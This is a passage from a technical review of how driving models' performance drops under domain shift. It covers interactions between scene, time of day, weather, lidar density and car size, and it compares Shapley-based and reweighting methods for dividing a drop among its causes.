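An episode lasts up to 200 simulator steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds. Mallak and Maalouf define success as completing all 200 steps, and route completion as the share of steps completed before a failure. Their table lists success rates such as 60.6%, but 100 pass-or-fail episodes per environment can only produce whole percentages. The figures are therefore either averages over repeated runs or route completion.

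The table compares their average drops for single changes with those of a model that trains only a small driving network on top of frozen features from BLIP-2, a general-purpose vision-language model.

| Change | Average drop across models | Drop for the BLIP-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2 | 39.4 |
| Day to night | 31.0 | 7.9 |
| Summer to spring | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 | 2.7 |
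| Summer to autumn | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Dry to rain | 6.9 | not tested |

City streets and darkness are equally harmful on average across models, but for BLIP-2, city streets are five times as harmful as darkness. The factors therefore also interact with the model, so the average does not describe any particular model.

The averages also cover different sets of models. All the rain tests in the main table take place in the city, so for a model trained only on rural roads, every rain test also changes the scene. Rain is the only change for just one model in the table, which had also trained on urban days. It scored 93.1%, or 6.9 points below 100, so the "average" for rain may be this single result.

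The same problem affects the pairs. City streets and night together lower performance by 28.6 points on average, less than either does alone. Going from a spring day to a summer night lowers it by 81.0 points, and going from an autumn day to a summer night lowers it by 68.8. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that season and time of day reinforce each other.

However, measuring these two drops requires models trained in spring or autumn. The spring model was trained on five recorded drives and the autumn model on one, both without pretrained features. The spring model averages 45.4% across all its shifted environments, compared with 88.5% for the BLIP-2 model. Measuring the interaction would also require the spring model's score on spring nights, but the main table includes night only in summer.

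From the rural summer baseline, the 16 environments allow interaction tests for only four of the ten pairs of factors: scene and time, scene and road users, time and road users, and season and road users. Snow and winter always occur together, so their effects cannot be separated.

### Counting the changes

Mallak and Maalouf also average the scores by the number of factors changed. The BLIP-2 model scores 89.0% after one change, 87.6% after two and 89.8% after three. They cite the rise between two and three changes as evidence that interactions are not additive.

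The three averages come from different environments. Five environments are one change away from the baseline, seven are two away and three are three away. Dry urban days, by far the hardest for this model, appear in the first two groups but not in the third. Without them, the averages decline steadily, from 96.1% to 91.6% to 89.8%.

A similar imbalance affects Mallak and Maalouf's advice to train on winter data where conditions are likely to differ in only one factor. A model trained on snowy winter days averages 98.0% after one change, while a comparable model trained on summer days averages 65.5%. But only one environment in their main table differs from a snowy winter day with cars by a single factor, and that factor is the replacement of cars with animals. The summer model's single changes include moving to the city and switching to night.

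In models without pretrained features, the first change seems to do the most damage. The convolutional network falls from 100% to 40.9% after one change, and then only to 40.7% and 39.2%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model at 40.9% can't lose another 59 points. Adding the individual drops to predict the combined drop therefore makes a weak model's interactions look negative, even if further changes do as much proportional damage as the first.

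### Is the city easier at night?

For scene, time and road users, the BLIP-2 model's results form a complete design of eight conditions, with two rainy ones in addition (success in %):

| Other road users | Rural day | Rural night | Urban day | Urban night | Urban day, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 92.1 | 60.6 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| Animals | 97.3 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

The earlier interaction of −32.1 points between city and night comes from the tests with cars. Adding the separate drops for city and night predicts a loss of 47.3 points, or a success rate of 52.7%. Multiplying instead of adding predicts 55.8%, but the model achieves 84.8%. With animals, the interaction is −33.5 points. Averaged over all four pairings, night raises success by 6.9 points, but this average describes neither setting well because night lowers success in the countryside and raises it in the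 city.

Something about dry urban days seems to be difficult for the model. In the city, its success is 24.2 points higher at night than in daytime, and rain raises its success on urban days by 20.1 points with cars and 21.2 with animals. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the night-time gain to urban lighting, which could well be why darkness does less harm in the city than on an unlit rural road. But to explain the gain over daytime, street lamps would have to be better for the model than daylight, and they can't explain the effect of rain.

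Other models tested in VISTA show a similar pattern. Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Anywhere*, compared four policies in the same kinds of environments, using the share of a roughly 20-second episode that the car drove without failing:

| Policy | Rural day | Rural night | Urban day | Urban night | Urban day, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained from scratch | 100 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 69 |
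| Features from segmented image regions | 72 | 35 | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Image-only transformer features | 100 | 80 | 77 | 81 | 81 |
| BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89 | 62 | 78 | 81 |

For all four policies, city and night together reduce success by 24 to 60 points less than the sum of their separate drops. For the first policy, adding the drops predicts a success rate of −15%, and multiplying the fractions of success retained under each shift predicts 17%, but the actual rate is 45%. Rain improves this policy's urban driving, but night doesn't.

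*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) added nine variants of the BLIP-2 policy. Of all 13 policies, 12 do better in the city on rainy days than on dry ones, and 11 do better at night than by day when the other road users are cars. These counts are weaker support than they appear, because ten of the policies use BLIP-2 features and all rely on the same simulator data.

That data consists of about two hours of real driving, from which VISTA generates new viewpoints (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). The 16 environments in Mallak and Maalouf's main table combine eight kinds of recording with two types of road user. If the two hours were divided equally, each kind of recording would have about 15 minutes. The dry urban recordings could easily include a sharp bend or a narrow street that the others lack.

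Mallak and Maalouf's appendix doesn't rule this out. The shared routes and seeds make comparisons between models fair, but Mallak and Maalouf don't say that the day and night tests use the same streets. The matching result with animals doesn't rule it out either, because those tests probably use the same recordings.

Unfamiliar cars are another hidden change, but their effect is probably too small to explain the result. In *Drive Anywhere*, every shifted environment with cars includes car types that were absent from training. If these cars lower the score by c points, each single-factor drop includes c, and so does the joint drop. Adding the two single-factor drops counts c twice, which creates a false interaction of −c. If Mallak and Maalouf used the same setup, c is probably only a few points, since their BLIP-2 model loses just 1.8 points in spring and 3.4 in autumn.

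The dry urban days are not hard for every model. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights and urban days to the BLIP-2 model's training data, the model scored 87.5% on urban days with animals and 86.8% on urban nights with animals. The original model therefore struggled mostly because urban days were unfamiliar. This result doesn't show whether training on the urban recordings taught the model the streets or their appearance in sunlight.

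Recording the same streets by day and by night would separate the effect of light from that of the streets. An investigator could also redraw the urban day recordings as night scenes, with a control re-rendering to measure the effect of the editing itself. If the success rate on the same streets is higher at night, the light is responsible. A quicker check would be to see whether the failures on dry urban days cluster on a few stretches of road.

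### Sensors, weather and object size

Whether weather matters can depend on the sensor. *L4DR* (2024) found that in the K-Radar recordings, lidar returned clearly fewer points in bad weather, while the number of 4D radar points showed no clear relation to weather. This is an interaction between sensor and weather in the sensor data, not in a detector's score. The scenes also differ between weather types, as in the radar comparisons on the same dataset.

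Yang and Bos (*Beyond the Snowflakes*, 2026) tested lidar detectors on two snowy datasets, WADS-3D from Michigan (64 channels) and CADC from Canada (32 channels). They ran the detectors on the original scans and again after filtering out the falling snow, so within each dataset only the airborne snow changed. Filtering improved AP by 6.72% on average on WADS-3D and hardly at all on CADC. They conclude that filtering is essential for high-resolution sensors in extreme snow.

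The datasets differ in more than the number of channels. WADS-3D has heavier snow, with up to 19,386 snow points per frame compared with 4,447 in CADC. Yang and Bos used detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI scans for WADS-3D, but fine-tuned the CADC detectors on half of the CADC frames. Deleting every second beam from the WADS-3D scans and repeating the filter test would show how much the number of channels matters.

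Their results also show why comparing light and heavy snowfall is a poor substitute for varying snowfall alone. AP rose with the amount of falling snow in both datasets, with or without the filter, which would suggest that snowfall helps. But the cars in the snowier frames also had more laser points, perhaps because settled snow enlarges the cars and reflects the laser better.

In a camera-lidar detector, the sensors can also compensate for each other. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) uses a full 2-by-2 design, testing the detector with neither sensor blocked, only the camera blocked, only the lidar blocked, and both blocked. Blocking the lidar hurts detection more than blocking the camera, and a clean camera helps maintain detection when the lidar is badly blocked. These faults are artificial, though, and real snow would affect both sensors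 at once, to different degrees.

When testing whether lidar and object size interact, the number of beams that hit the object may be a better variable than the sensor's total beam count. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside lidars across object classes and distances. An 80-beam lidar performed about as well as a 128-beam one because their downward-facing beams were nearly identical. Each additional beam on the object was associated with an increase in average IoU of 0.18 points for CenterPoint and 0.28 for SECOND.

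The number of beams on an object is roughly its angular height divided by the spacing between beams. Halving the sensor's beams therefore removes more of them from a nearby truck than from a distant pedestrian, although both lose half. So sensor and angular height can interact if the investigator measures the number of beams lost, even if they don't interact for the share lost.

Earlier studies have separately thinned lidar scans and resized cars, and combining the two methods would directly test whether lidar resolution and car size interact. An investigator could make three altered copies of KITTI's test scans, one thinned to 16 lines, one with the cars stretched to Waymo's average size, and one with both changes, then run the same KITTI detector on the originals and all three copies. The streets and traffic would be the same in all four versions. But stretching a car adds no lidar points,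 so the test would isolate the effect of box size and miss the effect of the extra points that a larger car provides.

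## Dividing a drop into shares when factors interact

When factors interact, their change-one effects don't add up to the joint drop. An investigator who wants shares that do add up has to decide how to divide the interaction among the factors. One option is to change the factors one after another and assign each the drop it adds. These shares sum to the joint drop but depend on the order of the changes, as in the Pliocene climate example.

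In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, the BLIP-2 policy lost 39.4 points in the city, 7.9 at night and 15.2 in the city at night. Suppose the scene changes first and the time of day second. The city then gets 39.4 points and night gets 15.2 − 39.4 = −24.2. In the opposite order, night gets 7.9 and the city gets 15.2 − 7.9 = 7.3. (If the day and night tests use different streets, the shares partly describe the streets.)

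### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a factor's credit over every order. For n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ D(S ∪ {i}) − D(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of factors that doesn't contain i, including the empty set. The right-hand bracket is the drop that i adds once the factors in S have changed. The fraction in front is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly those factors come before i.

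With two factors, each order gets half the weight, so the city's share of the drop is (39.4 + 7.3)/2, or about 23.4 points, and night's share is (7.9 − 24.2)/2, or about −8.2 points.

With three factors, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each other factor alone and 1/3 for the other two together. In the invented example with a coarser lidar, rain and larger cars, the lidar's share is 20/3 + (24 − 18)/6 + (35 − 15)/6 + (39 − 33)/3 = 13 points. Rain's share is 11 and the cars' share is 15, for a total of 39. The cars' share stays at 15 because they don't interact with the other two factors. Half of the −14 interaction between the lidar and rain goes to each, which lowers the lidar's share from 20 to 13 and rain's from 18 to 11.

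Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. He proved that it is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A factor that never changes the score, whatever else has changed, gets zero.
- Two factors that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a factor's share of the combined drop is the sum of its shares of the two separate drops.

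The fourth property is convenient for mAP because it makes a factor's share of the drop in mAP the average of its shares for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. But it is the hardest to defend as a requirement, and other rules are possible without it. For example, dividing the joint drop in proportion to the change-one effects satisfies the other three properties (unless those effects sum to zero). That rule would give the city 12.7 points and night 2.5, so even the sign of night's share depends on whether one requires the fourth property.

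In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang and colleagues point out a further advantage of Shapley shares, which is that swapping source and target changes each share's sign but not its size. Change-one effects lack this symmetry when factors interact, because they are all measured from the source.

### Which numbers to use

| | City | Night | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-one effect | 39.4 | 7.9 | 47.3 |
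| Restore-one effect | 7.3 | −24.2 | −16.9 |
| Shapley value | 23.4 | −8.2 | 15.2 |

A negative share means that changing the factor raised the score on average over the orders. Night's share is negative because its 24.2-point gain in the city outweighs its 7.9-point loss on rural roads. Negative shares make percentages awkward, since the city would account for 154% of the drop and night for −54%.

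A company that drives on rural roads by day and is deciding whether to add night or city service needs the change-one effects. If it already drives in the city at night, it needs the restore-one effects, because moving to rural roads would raise its performance by 7.3 points, while driving only by day would lower it by 24.2. A company that has decided to enter the city first and add night service later should use the credits for that order, which are 39.4 for the city and −24.2 for night.

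Shapley values suit a summary with no natural starting point or order of factors, such as a comparison of how much night affects a dozen models. They are a poor guide to what to fix. In the lidar example, the lidar's share is 13 points, but restoring the old lidar would recover only 6.

A report should give the interaction alongside the shares because policies that behave very differently can have the same shares. Another policy might lose 23.4 points in the city at any hour and gain 8.2 at night on any road. Its Shapley values would match those of the BLIP-2 policy, but its interaction would be zero instead of −32.1. With two factors, a reader can also use the interaction to recover the other rows of the table. Subtracting half of it from a factor's share gives the change-one effect, and adding half gives the restore-one effect. With more factors, the simplest approach is to publish D(S)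 for every combination, which takes 31 numbers for five factors.

The interaction also needs its own error bar. In a two-factor design with independent tests, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a Shapley share, so a share can look fairly precise even when the interaction it includes is very uncertain.

### Reweighting recordings to imitate a shift

The Shapley formula needs a score for every combination of factors. An investigator with only a trained model and two sets of recordings knows the total drop but none of the intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues estimate these values from the recordings themselves:

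1. They draw a causal graph of the recorded variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In a driving dataset, one arrow might run from time of day to the camera image.
2. They treat the distribution of each variable, given its direct causes, as one factor. In the driving example, the factors would be the proportion of night frames and the appearance of images at a given time of day.
3. For each set S, they define a mixed dataset in which the distributions in S match the target and the others match the source.
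4. They imitate this dataset by giving each source sample a weight, which is its probability under the mixed distributions divided by its probability in the source.
5. They compute the model's weighted average error for every set and put the results into the Shapley formula.

Suppose that 20% of source frames and 60% of target frames come from night drives, with equally many cars in each frame. In the source, a detector misses 10% of cars by day and 30% at night, or 14% overall. Weighting the existing source frames by 0.6/0.2 = 3 for night and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for day raises the miss rate to 22%, and this requires no new recordings. The larger proportion of night frames therefore adds 8 points to the miss rate on its own.

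Now suppose the target's images are also harder at any given time of day, so the detector misses 15% of cars by day and 45% at night. That change alone would cause a drop of 7 points, and both changes together would cause a drop of 19. The interaction is 4 points, and the Shapley values are 10 for the proportion of night frames and 9 for the appearance of the images.

Nobody can count how often a particular image occurs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights with classifiers. One classifier uses a variable and its causes to predict whether a sample comes from the source or the target, and another uses only the causes. Dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives the weight for that variable. They train the classifiers on 75% of the data and compute the shares on the rest.

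### Tests of the reweighting method

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on data where they knew what had changed. In one test, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour was a good but unreliable clue to the label, and then changed how colour related to the label. The method attributed the whole drop to this change for a network that relied on colour, and almost nothing to it for a network trained to ignore colour.

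The result depended on having the right graph. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph with a plain list of variables, colour got no share of the drop. The overall mix of colours hadn't changed, only the relation between colour and the labels, which a list of separate variables can't represent.

They also generated face images, changing between one and six of the nine distributions governing attributes such as glasses and baldness, then checked whether the largest shares belonged to the changed distributions. Average accuracy ranged from 72% with two changes to 100% with one. However, they selected as many distributions as they had changed, a number an investigator wouldn't normally know. If accuracy means the proportion of correct selections, picking six of the nine at random would already score 67%, so the method's 91% with six changes is less impressive than its 90% with three. Zhang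 and colleagues note that some changes may not have affected the model, in which case a small share would be correct.

In a medical example closer to practical use, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict intensive-care deaths on Midwestern data that deliberately included too few older patients, then tested it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. The figures are reassuringly close, although retraining measures a different quantity.

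The method needs a lot of data even for simple problems. Zhang and colleagues tested its precision on an example with one input and one output, where the exact shares of the change in squared error are −0.064 and 0.169. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives the typical error of each share:

| Samples | Typical error, input's share (exact: −0.064) | Typical error, output's share (exact: 0.169) |
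|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | below 0.03 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 samples, the errors are as large as the shares. These figures come from the flexible classifier that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments. With a simpler, linear classifier, the typical error for the input's share stayed at about 0.063 even with 50,000 samples. Always answering "zero" would do equally well on that share, although Zhang and colleagues describe the errors as relatively small. Driving data would probably need even more samples, because frames from one drive are far from independent.

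### Why two cities or two lidars may not overlap

Reweighting also assumes that the investigator knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it, that the distributions can shift independently, and that both domains have labels. The error must be an average over samples, which rules out AP because AP depends on how all the detections in the test set rank against each other. A miss rate at a fixed confidence threshold would work.

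For driving data, the most restrictive assumption is overlap, which requires everything that occurs in the target to occur at least occasionally in the source. Overlap is necessary because weights only change how much existing samples count. All of KITTI's scans come from a 64-beam lidar, so reweighting cannot turn them into 32-beam scans. Similarly, reweighting Boston's drives cannot produce left-hand traffic. An investigator can reweight for rain or darkness if the source contains some rainy or dark drives, but the lidar and the driving side are usually the same throughout a city's recordings.

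The software may not warn the user about this. A classifier rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero or one, so the weights stay finite and the calculation still produces a number. Suppose that ten of 10,000 source frames resemble the target and get a weight of 900 each, while the others get 0.1. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 12. The result then depends on roughly a dozen frames, possibly all from one drive. Lidar datasets are likely to have this problem, given how easily Wang and colleagues' classifier distinguished between them.

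Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky designed *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* for domains that overlap only partly. To approximate the shared distribution, they give each sample a weight based on a classifier's probability that it came from the other domain, so the samples that are hardest to place count most. The effect of different inputs then splits in two, which makes three terms in all:

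- inputs that occur in both domains but are harder than the average source input
- a changed relation between inputs and correct answers
- inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source

The terms can point to different remedies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, and the third term accounted for most of its drop on the general population. Training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely contained too many young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

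For a new lidar, nearly the whole drop would probably be assigned to the terms for changed inputs. That would confirm that the scans differ, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether the beams, the cars or the streets were responsible.

Comparing a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs can increase the overlap between domains, but it can also change how the drop is divided. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky did this for networks that classify land use in satellite images. With ordinary training, most of the drop came from changed features. They then tested a network trained to make the two domains' features hard to tell apart. It was no more accurate on the target, but most of its drop came from a changed relation between features and labels. Training a network to produce similar features for two cities may therefore only move the drop from one term to another.

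*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* does not need a full causal graph. It splits the drop between broad groups of variables in one fixed order, then uses Shapley values to rank the variables within a group by how well a shift in each explains the pattern of losses. In one case study, the accuracy of a model that predicts hospital readmissions fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on heart-failure patients. A simple comparison of averages flagged nearly every variable, while the decomposition singled out two of 16 diagnosis codes.

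The variable-level results are shares of explained variation, not accuracy points, so they can't be compared directly with values of D(S). The method also needs variables that are meaningful on their own, such as diagnosis or income, and the coordinates of a single laser point are not.

### Attribution without target labels

Labels for a new city are expensive, and Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, propose a method that doesn't need them. They call it explanatory performance estimation. It attributes the drop to parts of the input, such as pixels:

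1. An algorithm matches target samples to source samples so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This is known as optimal transport.
2. Each target sample borrows the label of the source sample it matches best.
3. To imitate a partial shift, selected pixels keep their target values and the rest take the values of the matching source image.
4. The model's error on these mixed images goes into the Shapley formula, with the pixels as the factors.

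Decker and colleagues tested this on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They added eight kinds of corruption that resemble camera faults or changes in the surroundings, such as specks on the lens, noise, fog and excess brightness. Since they had the clean version of each image, they could restore groups of pixels and measure how much of the error disappeared.

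This recovery correlated with the pixels' estimated shares at 0.74 to 0.82 for dots on the image, but only 0.25 to 0.72 for fog. Neither of the two simpler methods in the comparison exceeded 0.32 on any corruption. The method therefore works best when the damage is local, as with a dirty lens, rather than spread across the whole image, as with fog.

In another test, Decker and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels with the largest shares and retrained the model. If those pixels caused the drop, most of it should disappear. On average, 20% of the drop remained for images of clothing and 37% for digits, but 96% remained for chest X-rays. Good agreement in the restoration test therefore does not guarantee that removing the pixels with the largest shares will eliminate the drop.

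The method assumes that the shift leaves the labels unchanged. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the labels differ by at most ε between matched samples, and the error measure lies between 0 and 1, the estimated error is off by at most 2ε. Dirt on a lens satisfies this assumption because the road users stay where they were. A new city generally violates it, since a street in Phoenix has no counterpart in Karlsruhe with every car in the same place. The borrowed 3D boxes would therefore be wrong even if the matched scenes looked alike. The method would also miss differences in labelling rules, because all the labels come from the source.

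Decker and colleagues criticise methods like that of Zhang and colleagues for requiring complete causal knowledge, which they consider unattainable in practice. Their own method avoids that requirement, but it only shows which pixels contribute to the drop. Nightfall and a new camera can both change every pixel, so the method doesn't distinguish between them.

### Use on driving data

No published study seems to have used any of these methods to divide a driving model's drop from one domain to another into shares. *Divide and Merge* (2025) applies related Shapley-based values to the end-to-end driving model UniAD, but uses them to examine how learning to predict motion interferes with detection and tracking. The values measure how much each internal feature contributes to classifying an object, so they don't measure the effect of a new city or sensor.

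Recent work on other kinds of data has similar gaps. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with unusually large drops, which an average can hide. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains changes in a model's predictions, notes that earlier methods either assume the causes or form of the shift are known, or give only a coarse split. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) detects shifts by tracking which inputs a model relies on. This method cannot predict how much performance will fall, and its usefulness for images is an open question.

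The closest parallel to driving is a study of brain scans. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) adapts Zhang and colleagues' method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions. It divides the drop between image acquisition, which includes the scanner, and the annotators' habits, much as a driving team might want to separate the effect of the lidar from that of the labelling rules. The data covered 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators.

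With a different annotator, the method attributed 7.4 points of the drop in overlap score to annotation and 1.6 to acquisition. With a new centre, it attributed 6.5 points to acquisition and 2.6 to annotation. The expected factor received the larger share both times, but the reported spreads are 8.9 and 7.1 points in the annotator test, and 9.1 and 5.8 in the centre test. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that acquisition received a share in the annotator test because different annotators may have labelled different cases. They have not checked the shares against a known answer, and recommend doing so with synthetic data.

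A driving team could run a cleaner version of the annotator test by having two groups of annotators label the same drives under different rules. The scans would be identical, so any share the method gave the sensor would be an error. CamShift allows the opposite check, since its two sets of images differ only in camera position, so labelling should get no share. But every CamShift image comes from one camera setup or the other, so reweighting could fail for lack of overlap.

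## Where attributions of the same drop agree and disagree

Wang and colleagues blame car size for most of the accuracy that lidar detectors lose between datasets. In *LiDAR Distillation*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022) call point density the key factor. Both can be right, because they drew their conclusions mainly from different pairs of datasets.

Two attributions can agree to different degrees:

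- Same sign: both find that a factor lowers the score, or both find that it raises it.
- Same ranking: both put the factors in the same order of importance.
- Same share: both assign a factor about the same fraction of the loss.

An engineer can use the sign of an attribution to decide whether a correction is worth trying, and the ranking to decide which one to try first. They need the share to estimate how much accuracy to expect back.

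A comparison is fair if both studies use the same source, target, model and metric (including the overlap threshold and the rule for which cars count) and estimate the same quantity. For example, a total drop and a transfer loss can have opposite signs even when both are exact.

### Car size on nine dataset pairs

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, tried statistical normalization, Wang and colleagues' method of resizing the source cars to the target's average, on nine pairs. They used SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND that also estimates how well each box fits, and repeated four of the pairs with PV-RCNN. Both detectors are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but few later studies cover as many pairs. The table shows the transfer loss in 3D AP for cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, and the share that resizing recovered:

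| Source → target | Transfer loss, SECOND-IoU | Share recovered, SECOND-IoU | Share recovered, PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 46.0 | 69% | 69% |
| Lyft → KITTI | 18.1 | 53% | – |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 55.5 | 6% | 27% |
| Lyft → Waymo | 13.2 | 12% | – |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 17.6 | 8% | 5% |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 17.4 | 4% | – |
| Waymo → Lyft | 14.4 | 0% | −14% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 51.5 | −6% | – |
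| nuScenes → Waymo | 41.7 | −15% | – |

From Waymo to KITTI, the studies even agree on the share of the loss recovered. Wang and colleagues' PointRCNN recovered 61% of its loss on cars of moderate difficulty, against 69% for both of Yang and colleagues' detectors. In bird's-eye view, the three figures are 73%, 72% and 67%. The two studies define moderate difficulty differently, which makes the comparison imperfect but the agreement more impressive.

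On the six pairs without KITTI, resizing recovers between −15% and 12% of the drop. This also fits the earlier study, where resizing recovered an average of 1.4 of the 25.5 points lost on such pairs.

The exception is nuScenes to KITTI, where the studies disagree even on whether resizing helps or hurts. In bird's-eye view, resizing recovered 87% of PointRCNN's loss on nearby, unobstructed cars, but it lowered SECOND-IoU's score from 51.8 to 40.0 and PV-RCNN's from 68.2 to 60.5.

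At a looser IoU threshold of 0.5, resizing cut SECOND-IoU's bird's-eye AP from 84.3 to 48.3. The AP at 0.7 was 61% of the AP at 0.5 before resizing and 83% after. Training on the resized data therefore seems to have improved the boxes the detector still got roughly right, but made it miss many cars it used to find. It isn't clear why, but the 6% in the table is probably a poor estimate of how much car size matters on this pair.

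### Lidar density on the same pair

Wei and colleagues thinned Waymo's scans to resemble those of nuScenes. They sorted the points into beams by clustering their vertical angles, then deleted whole beams. The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over twice the vertical angle of Waymo's 64, so matching its spacing means keeping only 16 of Waymo's beams. The nuScenes lidar also records about half as many points per beam, so for the closest match they also deleted every other point in the beams they kept.

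SECOND-IoU did better on nuScenes as the match got closer. Its 3D AP rose from 17.2 with full scans to 20.7 with 32 beams, 21.5 with 16, and 22.9 with 16 half-filled beams. Its score on Waymo fell from 54.0 to 40.0 over the same steps, so a generally better detector can't explain the gain.

Wei and colleagues' uncorrected detectors have exactly the same scores as Yang and colleagues' on this pair, and they took the resizing results from Yang and colleagues' paper. This gives a fair comparison of the two corrections. Measured against Yang and colleagues' target-trained detectors, they recovered these shares of the loss from Waymo to nuScenes:

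| Correction | SECOND-IoU, 3D | SECOND-IoU, bird's-eye | PV-RCNN, 3D | PV-RCNN, bird's-eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car size | 8% | 2% | 5% | −2% |
| Lidar density | 32% | 41% | 24% | 47% |
| Lidar density and self-training | 41% | 48% | 29% | 51% |

(In self-training, a detector labels target scans itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about.)

Density ranks above size in every column, but it isn't necessarily the key factor, because most of the 3D loss remains after both density correction and self-training.

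The density figures also include some benefit from distillation. In this training method, the detector that sees thinned scans learns to imitate the internal features of one that sees denser scans. Wei and colleagues separated the two effects on KITTI, where they thinned the test scans and changed nothing else. For their third detector, PointPillars, the 3D AP on moderate cars was:

| Test scans | Trained on full scans | Trained on thinned scans | Thinned scans and distillation |
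|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 half-filled beams | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

The detector trained on thinned scans is the target-trained reference here, so the transfer loss at 32 beams is only 1.1 points. The full method gains 4.2 points, nearly four times that loss. With 16 half-filled beams, about three quarters of the gain comes from matching density. If that proportion held from Waymo to nuScenes, density would account for about 24% of SECOND-IoU's loss in 3D instead of 32%. Eskandar and colleagues recovered 21% on that pair by deleting lidar lines without distillation, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

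### Whether the cause changes with the target's sensor

The kind of error differs between target datasets. When the IoU threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.5, SECOND-IoU's transfer loss from Waymo to KITTI shrinks from 46.0 points to 2.3, but its loss from Waymo to nuScenes grows from 17.6 to 21.3. On KITTI, the detector mostly finds the cars but places their boxes inaccurately, as in Wang and colleagues' threshold sweep, while on nuScenes it has trouble finding the cars at all. PV-RCNN shows the same pattern.

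But the two cases differ in car size as well as in the target's sensor. *CornerPoint3D* points out that cars in Waymo and nuScenes are similar in size, while KITTI's differ from both. Changing the target from KITTI to nuScenes therefore adds a density mismatch and removes a size mismatch.

KITTI and nuScenes differ in both car size and lidar density. Without adaptation, PointPillars scores 1.1 on the transfer from KITTI to nuScenes. Resizing the cars raises this to 5.3, adding self-training gives 6.6, and adding Wei and colleagues' density method gives 9.3. The separate gains depend on the order in which the corrections were added. Wei and colleagues report that neither self-training nor their own method worked well without the size correction. Car size therefore still matters when the target has a sparse lidar, and the main cause seems to depend on which properties differ between the two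 datasets and by how much.

Waymo and Lyft don't differ much in car size or number of beams, and resizing doesn't help. Yang and colleagues noticed that Lyft's annotators often left cars at the sides of the road unlabelled. A detector trained on Waymo finds these cars and is penalized for false alarms. Loosening the threshold reduces SECOND-IoU's drop only from 14.4 to 12.6 points, as one would expect if missing labels cause much of it.

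### Tests with newer detectors

*GBlobs* used Voxel R-CNN and replaced the absolute coordinates of the laser points with a summary of each small group of points, made up of their average offset and a covariance matrix that describes how far they spread in each direction. This beat the best earlier method by more than 21 points of mAP from Waymo to KITTI and 12 from nuScenes to KITTI. The improvement from Waymo to nuScenes was small, and the paper names the move from dense to sparse scans as the main remaining obstacle.

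That supports the importance of density on nuScenes but complicates the case for car size on KITTI, because the new encoding greatly improves transfer to KITTI without using any information about the target's car sizes. A detector that relies less on absolute position may also judge sizes better, in which case the encoding and the resizing partly correct the same boxes.

*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) found a similar division in segmentation, where a model labels individual laser points. It trained models on points accumulated over several scans, which should make them less dependent on one lidar's pattern. Transfer between Waymo and nuScenes improved by 7 to 8% in both directions. The method also modestly outperformed an established competing method from Waymo to nuScenes, but not on pairs involving KITTI.

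Neither study applied a size correction and a density correction separately to the same pair, so the direct comparison between the two factors still relies on detectors from around 2020.

### Other factors, other methods

The studies of night, weather, viewpoint and location in earlier sections rarely use the same dataset pair, let alone the same model. The table lists their estimates next to those for size and density. A minus sign means the change lowered the score.

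| Factor | Intervention | Model | Metric | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car size | Yang and colleagues resized Waymo's cars to KITTI's average | SECOND-IoU, PV-RCNN | 3D AP | 69% of transfer loss for both |
| Car size | Yang and colleagues resized Waymo's cars to nuScenes's average | SECOND-IoU, PV-RCNN | 3D AP | 8% and 5% of transfer loss |
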